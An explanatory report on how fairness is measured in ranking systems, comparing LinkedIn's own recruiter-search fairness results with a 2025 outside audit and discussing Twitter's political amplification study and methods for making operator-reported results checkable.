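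*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) applied it to older versions of two LinkedIn systems. For InstaJobs, the paper focused on members who scored just high enough to get a notification, which avoids infra-marginality. Men in that group had better outcomes than women. In a simulation that corrected the scores but sent the same number of notifications for each job, more went to men, and the total outcome rose by almost 1%. For People You May Know, which ranks possible new connections, women did better than men with similar scores, so the bias was in the opposite direction.

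Attention could still affect the second result. Yu and Saint-Jacques counted a person's outcome only if that person had appeared on the viewer's screen, which excludes cases where the viewer didn't scroll far enough to see them. But two people with the same score can have different ranks in different lists. If women with a given score tend to face weaker competition, they will rank higher than men with that score and may get more connections for that reason alone. The ranker would then seem to underrate women even if its scores were accurate.

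A few very active users can also distort the comparison. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which each group started with 50,000 records. Adding 10,000 records from ten people reversed which group seemed to have the advantage. The paper's version of the test, which gives each person the same weight however many records they have, recovered the original pattern.

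Passing the test means little if the two groups seldom get the same score. In another example from DiCiccio and colleagues, a lender gives every man a score below 0.5 and every woman a score above it. No man and woman share a score, so there is nothing to compare and the lender passes. DiCiccio and colleagues add a requirement that people with higher scores have better outcomes even when they belong to different groups. Similarly, a theorem in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) shows that a model making yes-or-no decisions can meet the parity condition while giving nearly everyone in one group a yes and nearly everyone in the other a no.

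An operator may have to use the group label to close a gap. LinkedIn's People Also Viewed feature, which suggests profiles similar to the one on the screen, underrated women, with a parity gap of 13.3%. Adding ordinary member data to the model reduced the gap only to 13.1%. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women eliminated the gap in tests on past data. In a live experiment, the adjustment reduced the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%.

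Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call the result equal treatment because a score now predicts outcomes equally well for both groups. But the score also now depends on gender, so an auditor with matched pairs could call the result unequal treatment.

### Pairwise fairness

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google, 2019) measures fairness using clicks. Its test compares two results that the system considered relevant to the same request, one clicked and one not, and checks whether the ranker scored the clicked one higher. The ranker is fair in this sense if it does so equally often for both groups, among clicks that led to similar engagement, such as time spent.

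Position bias would make the ranker look better than it is in ordinary logs. For a small fraction of requests, Google therefore chose two relevant results at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. Each result had the same chance of getting the better position, so the researchers didn't have to estimate position bias. The random order doesn't remove differences in attention caused by other things, such as an eye-catching picture.

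The researchers examined a group that made up about 0.2% of the items in a large recommender system. When they paired items from this group with other items, the ranker's accuracy was 35.6% higher if the clicked item came from outside the group. Ranking 81% of pairs correctly rather than 60% would be a gap of about this size, though the paper doesn't report the actual rates. After the researchers retrained the ranker with a penalty for this difference, the gap fell to 2.6%. Overall engagement was about the same in most of their live tests.

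Pairwise fairness can detect the ranker that scores people only by gender. That ranker places every man above every woman, so it orders a pair correctly 100% of the time when a user clicks on the man and not the woman, and 0% of the time when a user clicks on the woman and not the man. Yet it satisfies equal outcomes at equal scores, since each person's score is the true average for their gender. Beutel and colleagues use the same kind of ranker to prove that accurate scores don't guarantee pairwise fairness.

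Satisfying the two tests can also require opposite changes to a ranker. Before the retraining, Google's ranker placed the small group's items above others about as often as users preferred them. Afterwards, it placed them above others more often than users preferred them. An auditor who then ran an outcome test might find that the ranker favored the group.

Yu and Saint-Jacques criticise equalized odds, a measure closely related to pairwise fairness, because a ranker with perfectly accurate scores can fail it when the groups have different qualifications. Pairwise fairness has the same weakness, so failing it doesn't prove a double standard. A failure may still reveal that the ranker relies on group averages because it has too little information about individuals in the smaller group, a problem the outcome test would miss.

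Beutel and colleagues also assume that the earlier stage, which selects relevant items to rank, is fair. If that stage drops most of a group's items, the pairwise test does not include them.

### Inequality in A/B tests

An A/B test randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of a service and compares the average results. In *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), LinkedIn staff also compare how unequal the results are. They use the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with average x̄, it is

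A = 1 − (average of xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄,

where ε is positive but not equal to 1, and a higher value means a stronger dislike of inequality. Suppose one user visits the site once a week and another visits nine times. With ε = 0.5, the average of the square roots is 2. Its square is 4, the average number of visits is 5, and the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Someone with this ε would accept 20% fewer visits in total, eight instead of ten, if both users visited equally often.

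The index needs neither group labels nor an attention model. Not needing group labels is an advantage for LinkedIn, which lacked data on many members' ethnicity and religion, according to *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020). Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the method to thousands of experiments and found that changes with no effect on the average often affected inequality, and that making the site faster tended to help the least active members most. Kahn reported that managers had to consider the results but could still launch a change that increased inequality.

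Without labels, though, the index can't show who gained. If the woman in the example goes from nine visits to one and the man from one to nine, the index stays at 0.2. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also look for groups that a change affects differently, such as members with strong and weak networks.

A/B tests often split viewers between two versions of a ranking, but fairness to candidates concerns the people being ranked. The same candidate may appear to viewers of both versions, so the test can't cleanly separate that candidate's outcomes under each. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their measurements for People Also Viewed.

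Conclusions about InstaJobs depend on the test used. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that its notifications reduced inequality in members' engagement and narrowed the gap between people with strong and weak networks. By the outcome test, the system underrated men. Both can be true, because the first result concerns the effect of having notifications at all, and the second concerns how the system chose who got them.

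### What if the outcomes are prejudiced?

All these tests use outcomes that depend on people's decisions, and those people may discriminate. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, tracked recruiters on the Swiss public employment service's website. The data covered more than 450,000 searches (Swiss National Science Foundation, *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*). After accounting for the characteristics recruiters could see, Hangartner and colleagues found that recruiters contacted people from immigrant and minority ethnic groups 4% to 19% less often than Swiss citizens from the majority. Women were 7% less likely to be contacted in male-dominated occupations, and men faced a similar penalty in female-dominated ones.

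The study found no evidence that recruiters spent less time on the profiles of ethnic minorities. Prejudice on that site seems to have affected recruiters' decisions more than their attention, so even a perfect record of attention would not have shown it.

Suppose equally qualified men and women apply for engineering jobs, and recruiters contact 10% of the men but 9.3% of the women. A ranker that puts them in random order will often place a woman directly above a man, and the man will do better on average. If position has no effect, the outcome test will suggest that the ranker is biased against men. A ranker that has learned the recruiters' prejudice and always puts the men first will pass the test.

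Something similar could explain part of the InstaJobs result. Its outcome depends on whether members apply and whether recruiters respond. Yu and Saint-Jacques note that recruiters may be biased, and cite evidence that women hold back from applying more often than similarly qualified men. If either happened here, men would have had better outcomes than equally qualified women with the same score. The correction, which sent more notifications to men, would then have extended the women's disadvantage to notifications.

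Yu and Saint-Jacques argue that an operator should separate the algorithm's bias from users' bias because the remedies differ. Better scores won't stop a recruiter from discriminating, but drawing attention to experience instead of names and photographs might. This is a good reason to measure both, although an operator that trains its ranker on users' prejudiced choices still shares responsibility for the result.

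Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that their approach may preserve the status quo. They suggest using a small share of sessions to show people who may be qualified but whom the system has little data about. This could help people the ranker has overlooked, but if recruiters are prejudiced, more data on their choices will only give a more precise measure of that prejudice.

An operator could instead use an outcome that recruiters' first impressions affect less, such as job performance. But few candidates are hired, and the recruiters choose which ones.

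It could also keep information about group membership out of the ranker. According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a model trained on biased decisions is more likely to inherit the bias if its inputs reveal people's groups. In the engineering example, a ranker that couldn't infer gender would give equally qualified men and women the same score, so it wouldn't copy the recruiters' preference for men. But the men would still get more contacts at each score, and the ranker would do worse on the outcome test as a result.

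## What did an outside audit add to LinkedIn's own report on recruiter search?

LinkedIn Recruiter is a paid tool that companies use to search LinkedIn's members for people to hire. In 2018, LinkedIn began reordering the results so that men and women would appear in proportion to their numbers among the matching candidates. "LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products" (2018), an article in the British trade magazine *Recruiter*, gave the example of a search that matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women. Women would then be 40% of each page of results. GeekWire also reported that each page would have the same gender proportions as the full pool of candidates.

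LinkedIn staff reported in 2019 that the change had worked. In 2025, outside researchers ran their own searches and found larger gaps than LinkedIn had reported, mostly to women's disadvantage. They used LinkedIn's metric, but on different searches, with different labels and at a different time.

### How LinkedIn measures representation

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, define a group's skew at k as

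skew at k = ln(the group's top-k share / the group's target share).

The target share is the group's share of all members who match the search. If women are 40% of the matching members and 30 of the first 100 results, the skew for women at 100 is ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. A skew of zero means the group's share of the results equals its target share. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, so it describes whichever gender is worse off.

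The logarithm makes a shortage of a small group look worse than an equal shortage of a large one. Suppose women are 20% of the pool, so 5 of the first 25 places would be proportionate. A list with 4 women has a MinSkew of −0.22. A list with 6 women is also one person away from proportionate, but its MinSkew is only −0.05 because men, the larger group, are the ones below target.

LinkedIn chose an algorithm called DetGreedy to reorder the results. At each rank k, it multiplies each gender's target share by k. Rounding the product down gives the minimum number of people of that gender among the first k, and rounding it up gives the maximum. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, its best-scoring remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the best-scoring remaining candidate of any gender that hasn't reached its maximum.

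Behzad and colleagues describe DetGreedy as never comparing the scores of men and women. The published algorithm does compare them whenever neither gender is below its minimum number of places, and this can decide who comes first. Suppose 40% of candidates are women and every man scores higher than every woman. Men take the first two places, because 40% of two is 0.8, which the algorithm rounds down to a minimum of zero women. The minimum rises to one at third place, so a woman takes it, and women get ranks 3, 5, 8 and 10 in the first ten. If every woman scores higher than every man, women get ranks 1, 3, 6 and 8.

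Both lists follow the rule at every rank and have a skew of zero at 5 and 10. If attention falls by 10% at each position, women get 36% of the exposure in the first list and 44% in the second. If attention halves at each position, they get 16% in the first and 65% in the second.

### The 2018 experiment

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn randomly gave half of its Recruiter users the reordered results and the other half the old ones. The experiment covered hundreds of thousands of users.

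| | Old order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew at 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | – | Within 1% of the old figure |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | Within 1% of the old figure |

The differences in messages were not statistically significant, and LinkedIn then gave every Recruiter user the new order. Because LinkedIn assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that DetGreedy caused the improvement in the fairness figures.

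The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the base of the logarithm is unclear. The formula uses natural logarithms, which would mean the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target to 99%. But in their worked example, Geyik and colleagues give the skew of a group at half its target as about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm (the natural one is −0.69). If the software also used base 10, the worse-off gender went from about 55% of its target to 97.5%.

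The share of searches counted as representative depends on how long the lists were. A list counts as representative if no gender falls below its minimum at any rank. With four women among ten people, 30% of all possible orders meet this condition, compared with fewer than one in a billion with 40 women among 100 people. A third of the old lists passed, so many of them were probably short or had very few people of one gender. Geyik and colleagues don't report the lengths, so a reader can't tell how hard it was to reach 95%.

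### The outside audit

In 2023, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn wrote that the company would explore audits by "vetted external expert groups". Behzad and colleagues audited recruiter search without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. A full Recruiter licence costs many thousands of dollars a year and requires a meeting with LinkedIn, so they used the cheaper Recruiter Lite, which limits searches to 1,000 results and hides some profiles.

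The researchers ran 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, most of them on five consecutive days. Forty were for job titles such as "civil engineer" in the New York City area, and for each of these they collected the first 200 results. The other 38 were narrower searches that a language model drafted from real job advertisements. The researchers refined these until the whole list of results fitted within the 1,000-result limit. They didn't open any profiles, because LinkedIn uses a searcher's behaviour to adjust later results.

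In nearly all of the narrow searches that they analysed, women were underrepresented among the first 25 results, which is LinkedIn's first page. By about rank 100, the gaps had largely closed. Behzad and colleagues also estimated the average MinSkew at the end of each of the first four pages:

| Results counted | Average MinSkew | Worse-off gender's typical share of its target |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
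| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four averages were significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011. That holds even if LinkedIn used base-10 logarithms, since its figure would then be about −0.025 on the audit's scale.

These averages come from 72 searches, so at least 34 were job-title searches. The auditors never saw the full list for those searches and had to find a target elsewhere. In other parts of the study, they tried women's share of the first 200 results and women's share of the occupation nationally, but they don't specify which they used here. If they used the national figures, part of the shortfall could reflect who works in New York or who uses LinkedIn.

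### Would a random order do any better?

MinSkew is negative for every list that isn't exactly proportionate, whichever gender has too few places. If a list of 200 people, 30% of them women, were in random order, its average MinSkew would be about −0.20 in the top 25 and −0.07 in the top 100. A site that ignored gender would therefore also fall short of −0.011.

So the test shows that these lists were not as closely proportionate as the ones LinkedIn described. To see whether women did worse than chance, it is better to look at each gender separately. The extended version by Behzad and colleagues includes average shortfalls from the target, along with the same figures for randomly ordered lists (in percentage points):

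| | First 25 | First 50 | First 75 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, job-title searches | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Men, job-title searches | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Women, narrow searches | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Men, narrow searches | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Women, random order | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Men, random order | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Both genders fall about 3 points short in random order, probably because about 6% of places belong to people the auditors couldn't count as either. LinkedIn hid these people's profiles, or their names were unclear. Even a perfectly proportionate order would then leave each gender at 94% of its target, a skew of −0.06. This probably explains part of the shortfall in the MinSkew figures.

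Women's share of the first page was about 2 percentage points lower than it would have been in random order, or half a person in 25. In the job-title searches, the difference was gone by rank 50. In the narrow searches, it was still about 2 points at rank 100, or two people.

These differences are weak. If the spreads that Behzad and colleagues report are standard deviations across roughly 30 searches of each kind, the first-page differences from random order are only about one standard error each. The consistency across the narrow searches is better evidence, because the pattern also appeared in eight searches where LinkedIn hid almost nobody, though all eight were for technology jobs. A small group is also often missing from the first few places by chance. If 20% of candidates are women, a random order puts no women in the first three results about half the time.

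Behzad and colleagues tested whether the gaps could arise because a ranking can only place whole people. They subtracted the smallest skew achievable at each rank, and women were still well below target near the top. This correction is stricter than LinkedIn's rule, DetGreedy. If women's target is 7.8 places, the correction treats 8 as the best possible result, while DetGreedy also allows 7. The researchers also checked whether women's skew depended on their share of the pool and found no pattern.

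The auditors conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts the order by gender, because the gaps shrink further down the list. This inference seems weak, because when the target is a group's share of the whole list, the gap has to reach zero at the last candidate, whatever the order. In the narrow searches, the spread of women's skew across searches fell from 0.39 in the top 25 to 0.11 in the top 100. In random order, the fall was similar, from 0.34 to 0.14.

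The better clue is that skew rose and dipped around the ends of pages, at ranks 25, 50 and 75. Behzad and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn may optimise something at those points. LinkedIn's promise applied to each page, but if the software were balancing pages by gender, skew should have been close to zero at rank 25.

### Who stays on the first page?

A recruiter filling a job may repeat a search over several days. Behzad and colleagues therefore measured churn, the fraction of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day.

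| Churn in the first 25 results | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches, one day later | 39% | 34% |
| Job-title searches, four days later | 81% | 73% |
| Narrow searches, one day later | 45% | 38% |
| Narrow searches, four days later | 71% | 66% |

After accounting for the number of days between searches, women's churn was about 7 points higher than men's in the first 25 results and 4 points higher in the first 50. These differences were statistically significant, but those in the first 75 and first 100 were not. LinkedIn had published nothing on this, so it is the audit's clearest addition to the company's own report.

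It is less clear that higher churn hurts women as a group. Suppose the first page has eight women every day. If 39% of them leave, about three new women take their places. Women's total exposure stays the same, but more women share it, and a recruiter who comes back each day sees more different women. A woman who is on the page for only one day may still lose out if the recruiter doesn't look that day.

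The cause is also unknown, because the auditors couldn't separate the effects of hiring from those of reordering. LinkedIn may deliberately show recruiters new people. Women could also have had higher churn because they were nearer the bottom of the page, where a small change in score can push someone off. Behzad and colleagues ruled out group size as an explanation but didn't test position on the page.

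### Race

The live experiment in LinkedIn's 2019 report covered only gender, so Behzad and colleagues had no company figure for race to check. They used software to infer race from first and last names. On a sample of 400 people, the software's labels for four racial groups agreed with two human annotators only 65.5% of the time on average. The researchers then merged everyone except non-Hispanic White people into one group, which raised agreement to 72%.

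The results had no consistent direction. In the narrow searches with up to 15% of profiles hidden, White candidates were mostly underrepresented at higher ranks but overrepresented at the very top. In the searches with almost no hidden profiles, the direction varied between searches. Compared with national workforce figures, White candidates were underrepresented in nearly all the job-title searches, but New York's workforce differs from the country's. Churn did not differ significantly by race.

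With labels this poor, the audit could easily have missed a real gap. If 28% of labels are wrong in both groups at every rank, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4 points. Behzad and colleagues judged MinSkew unreliable for race and drew no firm conclusion.

DetGreedy would be harder to use for race because it can guarantee every group its minimum only when there are three groups or fewer. With more groups, two may need the same place in the ranking to meet their minimums. Geyik and colleagues propose another algorithm, DetConstSort, that provably avoids this problem, but LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simpler and kept more high-scoring candidates near the top.

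### Could both sets of figures be right?

| | LinkedIn's report | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| When | Three weeks in 2018 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Product | Recruiter | Recruiter Lite |
| Searches | Those that real recruiters ran | 78 that the auditors chose |
| Target share | Share of all matching members | Share of the visible list, or national figures |
| Gender labels | LinkedIn's own inferences | Inferences from first names |
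| Depth | Every rank, and averages for the first 100 | Every rank, and averages for the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 |
| Comparison | The old order, randomly assigned | LinkedIn's 2019 figure and random order |

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that LinkedIn replaced DetGreedy or changed its models in the years between the two measurements, in which case both sets of figures would be correct for their own dates. The company did change the product in other ways. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) reports on "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when a search returns an unbalanced pool and suggest filters to broaden it. Nudges affect who is in the pool, not the order in which candidates appear, and Behzad and colleagues never saw one.

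The product may also matter. Geyik and colleagues wrote that all Recruiter users got the new order, but they don't mention Recruiter Lite.

Hidden profiles could make a proportionate list look biased. Suppose the first page has 10 women and 15 men, which exactly meets a 40% target for women, and Recruiter Lite hides three of the women. The auditor then counts 7 women among 22 visible people, or 32%. LinkedIn and the auditor would both be right, because the full list is proportionate but this customer can contact too few women. But hidden profiles can't explain the gaps in searches where almost no profiles were hidden.

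Different gender labels would have a similar effect. Suppose 30% of candidates were women and the auditors' labels disagreed with LinkedIn's for a random 5% of people, the same rate as in their own manual check. A list exactly proportionate by LinkedIn's labels would then have an average MinSkew of about −0.09 at 25 and −0.04 at 100 by the auditors' labels. Both values are several times worse than −0.011, but still far from the audit's −0.360 and −0.213.

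DetGreedy could produce a small average gap even when it works as intended. If men usually score higher, the algorithm will tend to round women's numbers down, which leaves them about half a person short on average at any depth. On the first page that is 2 percentage points, which matches the difference from random order that the audit found there. At rank 100 it is only half a point, so rounding doesn't explain the results of the narrow searches. Individual searches also varied far more than rounding can explain. Women's share of the first page typically differed from the average by about 9 points, or more than two people, while the rule never allows a gap of even one person.

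These differences make a disagreement unsurprising, but they probably don't explain all of it. The audit is decent evidence that DetGreedy, as published, was not controlling the lists Recruiter Lite users saw in 2025. It does not undermine the 2018 experiment, and it is only weak evidence that women did worse than they would in a random order.

### How far do recruiters read?

Skew at 25, like any measure based on a top-k share, fits only recruiters who read exactly 25 profiles, or one page, with equal care. Suppose 10 of the 25 people on a page are women and the target is 40%. The skew is zero whether the women have the top ten places or the bottom ten. But if attention falls by 10% at each position, the women get 70% of the page's exposure at the top and 14% at the bottom. DetGreedy would prevent both orders, but the published averages alone can't show that it did.

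Some recruiters look at many more candidates than one page of results holds. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used records from Jobindex, a Danish job site whose own recruiters search for candidates. On average, they viewed about 106 CVs per job and clicked on 24. The median was 84 views, as many people as three or four LinkedIn pages hold. But the Jobindex recruiters used a list of recommendations and then their own searches, so they may not have gone far down any one list.

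As long as attention never rises down the list, exposure is a weighted average of top-k shares, so the audit's figures can be combined for different readers. If every recruiter stopped at the end of one of the first four pages, women in the narrow searches would be between 4.3 and 5.3 points short, whatever the mix of recruiters. In random order, the figure would be about 3 points. Knowing how far recruiters read within those four pages would therefore hardly change the result.

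The result could be different for recruiters who look at only the first few profiles. The audit's charts show the largest gaps there, but its published averages start at 25 profiles. Chance also has the most influence in those first places, and DetGreedy relies most on the scores there.

Recruiters may also open men's and women's profiles at different rates when they appear in the same positions. Quartz's *LinkedIn finds women are less likely to apply for jobs* reports LinkedIn data showing that recruiters were 13% less likely to open a woman's profile than a man's. If that applied to a perfectly proportionate list with 40% women, women would get about 37% of the profile views. This loss of 3 percentage points is larger than the first-page difference between LinkedIn's order and a random one. However, women's positions in the results could explain part of the 13% gap, and the article doesn't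 separate the effects of position and gender.

### What neither measurement covers

Both LinkedIn and the auditors mainly took the list of matching candidates as given, so neither would notice if the search missed qualified women, for instance because they described their skills in different words from the search. The auditors' comparison with national figures might reveal some of these omissions. Measured against those figures, women were further below target in searches for jobs such as software developer, civil engineer and construction manager, and men were below target in searches for human resources managers and interior designers. But those gaps also reflect real differences between New York's workforce and the country's.

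Neither study shows whether the ranker would score a man and an otherwise identical woman differently. Behzad and colleagues tried to create fictional profiles to test this, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult, and they also had ethical concerns.

It is also unknown whether the new order led recruiters to contact more women. The online hiring experiment in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* suggests that it could. In one version of a task to hire help with moving, the underrepresented group got about 17% of first choices when candidates appeared in the order used by TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The group got about 26% when a DetGreedy-style algorithm set the order, the same as when the order was random.

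LinkedIn could have answered this question for its own recruiters with its 2018 experiment, because it knew who received each message and had already inferred the members' genders. But Geyik and colleagues reported only the total number of messages, which could stay the same whether or not more of them went to women.

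## How could an outsider check a result that rests on the operator's data?

Suppose a hiring site reports that women get 40% of the attention in its search results, which is their target share. The site chose the metric, the target share and the threshold for calling a gap unfair, and a different reasonable choice could have reversed the result. An outsider with scraped lists and an assumed attention model could hardly improve on the site's measurement of attention, because the site has the logs and has measured how attention falls from one rank to the next.

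The site also decided which products to test and when to publish. Suppose women's true exposure is 3 percentage points below target, and random error typically moves each month's estimate by about 2 points. Over a year of monthly estimates, there is a 56% chance that at least one shows no shortfall. A company that published only its best month would mislead readers even though the measurement was real.

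Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the choice of metric. They give the example of a recruiter's search that returns 80 men and 20 women. By LinkedIn's default standard, the ranker treats the two groups equally if its scores predict outcomes equally well for both. Raising women's share above their share of qualified people belongs to a separate "product equity" strategy. They say that the industry has no consensus on this, and that their choice is consistent with a standard from Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. The choice is defensible, but an outsider can't recalculate the result with another metric without the company's scores, outcomes and group labels.

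Honest mistakes are also hard to catch from outside. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) note in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* that Facebook accidentally gave researchers faulty data through a programme called Social Science One, which undermined the studies that used it.

### What Twitter's staff could measure

An operator can also use its data to publish something unflattering that outsiders could not have found. When Twitter began ordering its home feed by predicted relevance in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. The research team included Twitter staff and a paid academic consultant.

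They counted a user as having encountered a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A party's amplification is then

(share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1.

If a party's tweets reach 10% of users with the chronological feed and 25% of users with the ranked one, its amplification is 150%.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than the largest mainstream left-wing party; in Germany, the difference was not significant. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in the United Kingdom. The ranked feed therefore raised the Canadian Conservatives' reach by about 87% relative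 to the Liberals', and the British Conservatives' by about 30% relative to Labour's. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

Twitter could record what appeared on each screen, so the team didn't need an attention curve. But the measure counts a tweet scrolled past in half a second the same as one read for a minute. Its baseline is the chronological feed, which gives more places to accounts that post more often. So the study is strong evidence that ranking changed whose tweets reached people, but whether right-wing parties got more than their fair share depends on whether the chronological feed is the right baseline.

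The result also depends on whether one measures amplification for parties or for individual politicians. Huszár and colleagues found no significant association between individual politicians' amplification and their party. The party and individual results can differ because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user encounters. The table shows two hypothetical parties, each with two politicians, and the same number of users on each feed.

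| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Each politician reaches the same 10 people | Each reaches 20 people, with no overlap | From 10 people to 40, or 300% |
| Party B | Each politician reaches 10 people, with no overlap | Each reaches the same 20 people | From 20 people to 20, or 0% |

All four politicians double their reach, so an analysis of individuals finds no difference between the parties. Twitter published both analyses, but a company that preferred a less controversial result could have published only the analysis of individuals without reporting any incorrect numbers.

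The randomised experiment still had limits. People on the chronological feed saw tweets that others had found and shared through the ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues think this made the groups more alike, so the study probably underestimates the effects. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the algorithm, so the ranked feed changed over the years. The experiment also doesn't show why the right gained more. For news, the size of the left's gain depended on which of two outside ratings of media bias the team used.

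Outsiders can attempt a smaller comparison with volunteers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* does this and estimates that the algorithm amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% for far-left participants who followed them. With only 51 such participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 43%. Efstratiou and colleagues analysed data from 2023 and found that the ranked feed gave right-leaning accounts a larger boost in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This agrees with the direction of Twitter's result, but the company had a new owner by then, so it can't confirm the 2020 figures. Only somebody with the original logs could recalculate those.

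### What could an operator release?

An operator could let outsiders use its data in several ways, which differ in what outsiders could then establish.

| What outsiders get | Claim it could support | What they still have to trust | Cost to privacy and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attention curve for each interface | An exposure gap in lists that outsiders collect | The operator's measurement of attention | Almost no privacy risk; competitors and spammers learn what each position is worth |
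| Exposure totals by group | An exposure gap across real searches | The logs, group labels and calculation | Low for large groups; totals for tiny groups can reveal individuals |
| Answers to queries on internal logs | A gap in exposure or outcomes, if the logs cover it | That the logs are complete and the operator allows the important questions | Random noise can protect users, but makes answers less precise |
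| A commissioned independent audit | Any claim the auditor actually tests | The auditor's competence and independence | The auditor may see trade secrets and personal data; the public sees a redacted report |
| Random swaps specified by the auditor | The position effect | The operator's record of clicks | Some users get slightly worse results; the totals reveal little else |

Of these options, releasing an attention curve probably takes the operator the least effort. Outsiders could apply the curve to their own lists, using whatever target share they think is right. They would also need its margins of error. Suppose women hold ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10, and the operator reports that rank 1 gets 25% of the attention and the last three ranks together get 12%. Women's exposure is then 37%, just below a 40% target. If each reported figure could be off by 2 points, the true exposure could be from 33%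 to 41%.

The operator would also need to publish separate attention curves for phones and computers. Suppose half of all searches happen on each type of device, and the first result gets 60% of the attention on phones and 20% on computers. If women come first in every computer search and in no phone search, first place gives them 10% of the total attention. An outsider who used the average curve, with 40% for first place, would credit them with 20%.

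Exposure totals avoid that mistake because the operator can apply the right curve to every search. They also cover searches that outsiders never see. But outsiders can't change the target, the labels or the attention model unless the operator publishes a separate total for each version.

An outsider can test whether the operator's totals are plausible. Suppose an auditor collects a large sample of searches and finds that women's average top-k share is between 28% and 34% at every depth. If users read all the lists in the same way and never pay more attention to a lower result than to a higher one, women's share of exposure in those searches must also be between 28% and 34%. If the operator reports 41%, either the auditor's searches are unusual, the auditor's and operator's labels differ, the assumptions about attention are wrong, or the operator has made a mistake. The auditor wouldn't know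 which, but could ask the operator to explain a specific discrepancy.

To make any published result checkable, the operator would have to disclose at least:

- the product, countries and dates it covers, and how the operator chose the searches
- the target share, and how many people the operator could not assign to a group
- how it measured attention, at which positions and with what error
- the exact formula and threshold
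- the results for other reasonable settings, including unfavourable ones.

The exact formula matters because a small ambiguity, such as the base of the logarithm in LinkedIn's 2019 report on recruiter search, can leave the size of an improvement unclear.

Fixing the analysis in advance would also help. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend that researchers register their plans beforehand and report all their analyses, to limit the choices they make after seeing the data. An operator could do the same by announcing that it will publish a given measure for a given product every six months, whatever the result.

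### Sending the question to the data

Imana and colleagues propose what they call platform-supported auditing, in which an outsider tests the operator's software without seeing the code or anyone's personal score. It has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads some content, such as a job advertisement, and a list of users whose group labels the auditor knows.
2. The platform calculates how relevant its software considers the content to each user.
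3. It counts how many people in each group fall into each band of scores, and adds random noise to the counts.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

The noise provides differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. In the proposal, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε people. Suppose the auditor uploads a list of 500 qualified women and 150 of them are in the top band. With ε = 1, the noise typically shifts the result by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of 2 points. If the auditor has to divide that ε equally among ten questions, the noise in each answer grows to about 3 points.

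Imana and colleagues calculated how many people an auditor would need, with the noise added, to test one measure: whether qualified people from different groups have the same distribution of scores. For typical settings, the number is about four times what it would be without the noise, and never more than 6.34 times. Recruiting that many volunteers could be expensive for a small organization, but the calculation undermines the argument that privacy makes such audits impossible.

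This test could show that the software rates a job advertisement as less relevant to qualified women than to qualified men. To audit a candidate search, an auditor would instead upload a search and a list of candidates. An adapted interface could also score matched pairs, so that an auditor could test for unequal treatment without creating fake profiles.

Two groups can have the same distribution across score bands and still get unequal exposure. Suppose every man scores 0.76 and every woman 0.75. All of them fall into the band from 0.7 to 0.8, so the measured gap is zero, but a ranking by score would put every man above every woman. An operator might also reorder the list after scoring it. To measure exposure, the auditor would have to ask for data on final positions and on how users divided their attention among them.

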